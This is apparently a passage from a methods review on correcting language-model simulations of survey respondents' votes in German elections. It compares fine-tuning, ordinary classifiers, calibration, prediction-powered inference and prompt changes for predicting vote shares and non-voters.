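Training on real respondents' votes helps most. After Holtdirk and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 80% of the GLES respondents, the predicted shares came close to the survey's, including those for non-voters, Die Linke and the AfD. But ordinary classifiers trained on the same people did about as well. Calibration can make the totals match exactly, though only if the researcher already knows them. Changing the prompt has less predictable effects, which vary by model.

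### Fine-tuning on respondents' own votes

In fine-tuning, the model sees the same kind of prompt as in a zero-shot test, followed by the person's real answer. Training then adjusts the model to make that answer more probable. If tokens 1 to *k* are the prompt and the rest are the answer, training tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i=k+1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

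The sum starts after the prompt, so the model learns to predict votes and doesn't waste effort on learning to write survey questions.

To see why this should correct the share of non-voters, imagine 100 people with identical descriptions, 15 of whom abstained. The average loss depends on the chance of abstention that the model gives each of them:

| Predicted chance of abstaining | Average loss |
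|---|---|
| 2% | 0.60 |
| 15% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.69 |

The loss is lowest at the true share, so training pushes a model that starts at 2%, roughly GPT-4o's zero-shot average, up towards the true 15%. Training also solves the problem of refusals. After enough training, every token that doesn't begin one of the eight answers has a negligible probability, so the first token can be read safely.

The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a smaller set of added ones, so the training fit on part of a single graphics processor. They divided the respondents into five parts, trained on four and predicted the fifth, and repeated this with each part until every respondent had a prediction. In three further experiments, they trained on only one kind of person but still predicted the votes of the full range of respondents.

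| Training respondents | Share of the survey | Fine-tuned models (3B and 8B) | Compared with zero-shot models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 80% | Close to the true shares, with or without party identification | Much better |
| Students only | 6% | Close with party identification; without it, too many left-leaning votes and non-voters | Better |
| Thuringia only | 5% | Closer than zero-shot models, which again gave Die Linke and the AfD far too many votes | Better |
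| Unemployed only | 2% | Too many non-voters | About equal, with GPT-4o slightly ahead |

The student experiment gave the most encouraging result. Students abstained more than respondents overall, but the fine-tuned models did not reproduce this higher rate as long as the prompt included party identification. Holtdirk and colleagues think these models combine what they learn from the sample with information they already had about the population.

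The Llama models start out predicting almost no non-voters, and the student sample contains too many, so training may simply have left the predictions somewhere in between. Fine-tuning on a group that abstains less than average would help to show whether the models draw on wider knowledge instead. If they do, they should still get the overall share of non-voters about right.

The advantage disappeared in the unemployed sample, which contained only 43 people. When the researchers varied the number of training respondents, zero-shot prompting was attractive only below about 5% of the data, or roughly 100 people. Fine-tuned Llama models performed best between about 5% and 40%, or roughly 100 to 800 people. Above that, ordinary classifiers are the better choice because they perform about as well and need far less computing power.

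### What ordinary classifiers learn from a biased sample

Holtdirk and colleagues also tried to rescue the classifiers with importance weighting. This counts a training respondent more heavily if such people are rarer in the training sample than among those whose votes the model has to predict:

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

If retired people on low incomes make up 10% of the survey but 2% of the training sample, each of them in the training sample counts five times. The table shows the results with party identification included.

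| Training sample | Classifier | Macro-F1, plain | Macro-F1, weighted | TVD, plain | TVD, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Logistic regression | 0.237 | 0.219 | 0.295 | 0.282 |
| Students | Random forest | 0.169 | 0.167 | 0.322 | 0.328 |
| Students | CatBoost | 0.186 | 0.199 | 0.349 | 0.407 |
| Thuringia | Logistic regression | 0.311 | 0.304 | 0.156 | 0.153 |
| Thuringia | Random forest | 0.325 | 0.330 | 0.126 | 0.123 |
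| Thuringia | CatBoost | 0.286 | 0.327 | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Unemployed | Logistic regression | 0.154 | 0.136 | 0.315 | 0.278 |
| Unemployed | Random forest | 0.130 | 0.133 | 0.299 | 0.302 |
| Unemployed | CatBoost | 0.089 | 0.165 | 0.325 | 0.333 |

Weighting barely improved the predicted shares, and most of the differences are within the margin of error. The choice of sample mattered far more. With a sample of about 100 Thuringians, the total variation distance (TVD) was between 0.13 and 0.16, less than half of GPT-4o's zero-shot 0.33, even though CDU/CSU and AfD voters are overrepresented in Thuringia. The student sample was slightly larger, but its TVD was around 0.3 because students' votes differ more from everyone else's.

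Removing party identification lowered macro-F1 in every row but changed TVD by at most about 0.02. This is further evidence that a classifier's predicted vote shares come from the votes in its training data, and that the facts about each person mainly help match votes to people.

### Training on whole answer distributions

Some researchers have no individual votes but do have published tables, such as how many people in a group gave each answer. A model can learn from these too. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained on country results from the World Values Survey, and Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained on results for 22 groups of Americans. Both minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human shares and the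 model's first-token probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_i P_{\text{human}}(i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{human}}(i)}{P_{\text{model}}(i)}$$

This loss penalises a model most for giving little probability to an answer that many people choose, as zero-shot models do with "non-voter". For people with the same description, it differs from the average loss on their individual answers only by a constant, so both kinds of training reward the same probabilities. In practice, they differ in the data they require.

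Suh and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center and tested them on questions they had not seen. The measure is again the Wasserstein distance, where 0 is a perfect match. Fine-tuning cut the distance for Llama-3-70B from 0.138 to 0.094. An even split over the answers would score 0.178, and a fresh sample of real people would score 0.031. The other three models improved by more than a third. The gains carried over to groups missing from the training data and to a different survey, the General Social Survey. Showing a model five solved examples in the prompt mostly did not improve on zero-shot prompting.

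More training data would help, but slowly. A quarter of the training set produced about three quarters of the improvement, and the researchers estimate that a set 25 times as large would reduce one model's distance from the survey only to 0.07.

Cao and colleagues found that new questions are harder to predict than new countries. They score the match between predicted and survey shares from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical distributions. The chat version of Llama-3-8B rose from 0.61 to 0.82 on average after training. It reached 0.88 to 0.89 on familiar questions in new countries, but about 0.78 on new questions. Even with a randomly chosen wrong country in the prompt, it scored 0.79. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how people in general spread their answers rather than how countries differ. The answers of all the models, trained or not, varied less between countries than real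 people's answers do.

For elections, this suggests training a model on past votes to predict the next one, since the question stays the same. The model might at least learn that abstaining is common. Neither study tried this, and Cao and colleagues removed options such as "refuse to answer" from their data because few people chose them. Preparing vote data this way would remove non-voters, whose share models already underestimate.

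Other projects train models on individual answers from many studies. According to *Beyond the Mean* (2026), one of them used 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants, and its prediction errors on new experiments were 26% to 30% lower than GPT-4o's. Such a model could suit a researcher with no survey answers of their own, but nobody has yet checked how well it predicts the share of non-voters.

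### Correcting the total with a few real answers

A small random sample can also correct a model without any training. Prediction-powered inference has the model predict everybody's answer, then uses the people whose real answers are known to estimate how far off it is. If *N* people have predictions and *n* of them also gave real answers, the corrected share of answer *i* is

$$\hat{P}(i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{p}_j(i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\bigl(y_m(i)-\hat{p}_m(i)\bigr)$$

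where $y_m(i)$ is 1 if person *m* really gave that answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model predicts 2% non-voters among 2,000 personas, and 200 of these people, chosen at random, say how they voted. Among the 200 the model also predicts 2%, but 14.5% abstained. The correction adds 12.5 points and brings the total to 14.5%.

However, the 200 people's answers alone would have given the same estimate. The margin of error is about plus or minus five points with or without the model, because a model that gives nearly everyone the same small chance of abstaining adds no information about who abstained. Predictions narrow the margin only if they vary with people's real answers, so this method is more promising for party choice than for turnout.

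The correction also requires a sample of people similar to those whose answers are being predicted. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes the standard version, in which both groups come from the same population. A sample of students would therefore produce the wrong correction. The paper also rules out drawing conclusions about a population from uncorrected synthetic answers. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) tested such corrections together with different prompts and fine-tuning, and found that even a small number of human answers can reduce the bias.

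A researcher with no new survey answers might correct a model's predictions using its errors on an earlier survey. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) does this for GPT-3.5's simulations of how warmly Americans feel towards various groups, using the gaps between simulated and real answers in 2016 to correct the simulations for 2020. Without a correction, the confidence intervals almost never contained the true average. The method depends on the errors being similar in both years. Vote predictions may not meet that condition, since Qwen3's predictions leaned towards opposite camps in Korean elections two years apart.

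### Calibration to known totals

Calibration changes the predictions afterwards so that they add up to totals the researcher already has. Bang and colleagues, who had found that simulated Americans are far too partisan, use it for questions with ordered answers. Their procedure moves probability along the scale until the totals match. Here is an invented example, in percent:

| | Oppose | Neutral | Support |
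|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Survey | 30 | 30 | 40 |

The model overestimates the share of "support" by 20 percentage points and underestimates "neutral" by the same amount. The procedure therefore moves a third of each persona's probability of "support" to "neutral", so a persona at 90% support and 10% neutral ends up at 60% and 40%. The personas stay in the same order of support, and the predicted totals match the survey exactly.

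A vote question needs another method, because "non-voter" has no natural place on a scale from Die Linke to the AfD. One option is to multiply the odds of an answer by the same number for everyone. If half the personas have a 3% chance of abstaining and the other half 1%, the predicted share of non-voters is 2%. Multiplying the odds by about nine raises these chances to 22% and 8%, which average 15%. The total would be just as correct if the model had given the higher chance to the wrong half.

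Researchers can't use calibration to find out how many people abstained or voted AfD, because it needs those numbers as input. They also can't judge a model by its totals after calibration, even if those are perfect. Bang and colleagues tested a program with no language model, which drew each answer at random from the known totals for the person's party. Its totals were right too, but its answers on unrelated issues were only half as correlated as real people's.

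Older totals can partly substitute for current ones. Bang and colleagues calibrated answers for the 2024 General Social Survey to the 2022 wave, and their method still reproduced the correlations between opinions better than the alternatives when they compared all methods at the consistency of real respondents. Election results can change much faster. A German prediction for 2017 calibrated to the 2013 result would have used totals from before the AfD entered parliament.

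The researcher also has to choose which totals to match. The official non-voter share of 23.8% would suit an estimate of the electorate, but not a synthetic copy of the GLES.

Weighting personas by age, sex or region corrects only the mix of people and leaves errors within each group untouched, as *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) explains. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) weighted its synthetic panels to match population figures, and average errors of about 18 and 11 points changed by 0.15 points or less. The German studies would gain even less from weighting, because their personas are already the survey's own respondents.

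### Adding engagement and independent opinions

Correct totals don't make the individual personas realistic. In one of the surveys that Bang and colleagues used, the answers of Qwen's personas on unrelated issues were still 1.54 times as correlated as real people's after calibration to each question's total. To loosen these links, they gave every persona three extra traits:

- **Political engagement:** 25% of personas follow politics closely, 35% somewhat and 40% rarely.
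- **Values:** each persona considers six values, such as tradition and security, more or less important.
- **Departures from the party line:** a persona may be more liberal or more conservative on an issue than others with similar politics. Highly engaged personas never depart from the line, and the least engaged do so on about four issues in five.

A random draw assigns these traits, so they contain no information about the real respondent, but they do make personas differ in a lasting way. Other remedies, such as invented life stories or a higher randomness setting, weaken the links mainly by making each persona answer more erratically. When Qwen's personas answered twice, those with such remedies switched sides in 15% to 18% of cases, compared with 7% for personas with the new traits and 8% for real people asked again after ten days.

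With the new traits and calibration within each party, correlations across issues fell to 1.10 times the human level on Qwen. On GPT-6.1-Sol, the traits helped under calibration to overall totals, but a simple instruction that people hold mixed views worked better under calibration within parties.

Adding low political engagement to the German personas might well raise predicted abstention. A survey question about interest in politics would be a better source for this trait than a random draw. The draw would make 40% of the personas uninterested in politics regardless of their other traits, so it couldn't identify who abstained, and the predicted share of non-voters would depend on that 40%.

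To make personas more consistent, Bang and colleagues raise each probability to the power 1/0.15 and rescale, which could remove nearly all non-voters. A persona with a 15% chance of abstaining and an 85% chance of voting would end up with a less than 0.001% chance of abstaining. Calibration would then have to restore nearly the whole category, with very little information left about which personas belong in it.

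### Better individual predictions, worse shares

A change that helps a model predict individuals can make its predicted shares less accurate. Suppose 60 of 100 people vote for party A, 25 vote for party B and 15 abstain. Predicting A for everyone is right 60 times but gives a TVD of 0.40. Assigning answers at random in the correct proportions matches the totals exactly but is right only about 45 times.

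Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, looked for this conflict with three current models and 340 Americans who had answered two questions about vaccines. They varied where party identification appeared in the prompt and whether the prompt was written casually or as a formal survey record. Individual agreement rose in 23 of 24 comparisons, though only seven of the gains were clear after correcting for the number of tests.

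The formal prompt's effect on the distribution of answers depended on the model. It made Claude Sonnet 4.6 better at matching individuals' answers about their confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, but moved its overall distribution further from the real one. It brought those of GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash closer. Claude's result was unusual, since 15 of the 17 clear changes in distribution were improvements. Presenting the person's details as a list instead of sentences helped in all six combinations of model and question.

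About 26% of the respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe, but with the basic prompt the three models predicted this answer for only 0%, 1% and 5%. On the other question, the models chose the middle of the scale too often. Huang and Lee suggest that the models avoid answers that signal having no opinion. If so, they may also misjudge the share of non-voters.

The predicted distributions also changed over time. When Huang and Lee repeated the basic prompt one or two months later, individual agreement hardly changed, but on vaccine safety GPT-5.4-mini's distribution improved and Claude's got worse. A prompt that produces the right share of non-voters today may not do so after the provider updates the model.

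Clearer wording can still be worth trying. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, had models choose between policies on behalf of people in Chile, France and Brazil. The original prompt gave each person's place on the left-right scale as a bare number. Stating that the ends meant "extreme left" and "extreme right" changed 20% to 28% of Qwen3-32B's choices. In Chile, the model's left-right divisions had run opposite to the real ones, and the new wording corrected their direction. But agreement with individuals rose by only three to four points, and the simulated preferences remained far less varied than real people's.

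### Errors that differ between groups of voters

Accurate overall shares can also hide large errors within groups. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, simulated voters in three American presidential elections with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B. Claude predicted about 82% to 85% of votes correctly, and its overall Democratic share was never off by more than 3.1 points. But its Democratic share among men was 8.5 to 10.6 points too low in all three elections, and an overestimate among women partly offset this error.

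Two obvious remedies failed. Asking about each voter five times and taking the majority answer changed almost nothing, because Claude gave the same answer every time for over 99% of voters. Telling the models not to under-represent the voting preferences of each person's racial or ethnic community raised Claude's error for Native American voters in 2020 from 12 to 26 points, though the sample included only 89 of them. The instruction seems to have encouraged the model to treat each community as a bloc.

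Removing some details from the profile worked better. Removing gender cut the largest error for a gender group by 42% for Claude and 22% for Llama. Removing education cut Claude's largest error for an education group by 64% but made no significant difference for Llama. Removing race, however, raised the average error across racial groups by about 40%. None of these changes significantly reduced individual accuracy.

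Removing a fact therefore seems to help when the model overrates it, and to hurt when it carries real information. The German results fit this, since the zero-shot models overestimated the extreme parties' shares when the models lacked party identification. Gender and residence in East Germany are better candidates for removal, because GPT-3.5 overrated both when it predicted votes for Die Linke. Nobody has tried removing them, and the study by Qi and colleagues can't show how this would affect the predicted shares of non-voters or third-party supporters, because it excluded both groups.

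### Which remedy fits which data?

The best choice depends mostly on what the researcher already has.

| Available data | What to try | Main risk for rare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Votes from a large random sample | An ordinary classifier | The total is right, but it misses most individual non-voters |
| Roughly 100 to 800 votes, or a biased sample of that size | Fine-tuning a model of 3B to 8B | The model copies the sample's surplus of non-voters |
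| Fewer than about 100 votes from a random sample | A strong zero-shot model, corrected with those votes | A very wide margin of error |
| Only the totals | Calibration | The wrong people become non-voters or AfD voters |
| Answers to other questions or earlier elections | Training on distributions | Untested for vote shares |
| No answers at all | Several prompts and models, to see how much the shares vary | No way to tell which result is right |

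Every comparison for which votes are available should include a classifier. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), four conventional models predicted individual respondents better than four language models did on all three outcomes. The known totals are another useful baseline. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) found that, without calibration, every language model it tested represented the range of real respondents worse than a method that used only each question's totals.

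Whatever the remedy, the researcher should compare the predicted and true share of every answer, with non-voters, Die Linke and the AfD listed separately, because a lower TVD may come entirely from better predictions for the large parties. The predicted shares should be average probabilities, since counting only each person's most likely answer can remove a rare one. The researcher should also report how much probability went to refusals before rescaling.

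Researchers can check whether the model correctly identifies non-voters by calculating precision and recall on respondents not used for training or calibration. Comparing predicted and surveyed shares by gender, education, region and party identification can then reveal errors that cancel out in the total.

These checks need hundreds of respondents. A random sample of 100 GLES respondents would contain about 15 non-voters and eight AfD voters. Measuring an 8% share to within two percentage points takes about 700 respondents. That is close to the number at which an ordinary classifier does as well as a fine-tuned language model.
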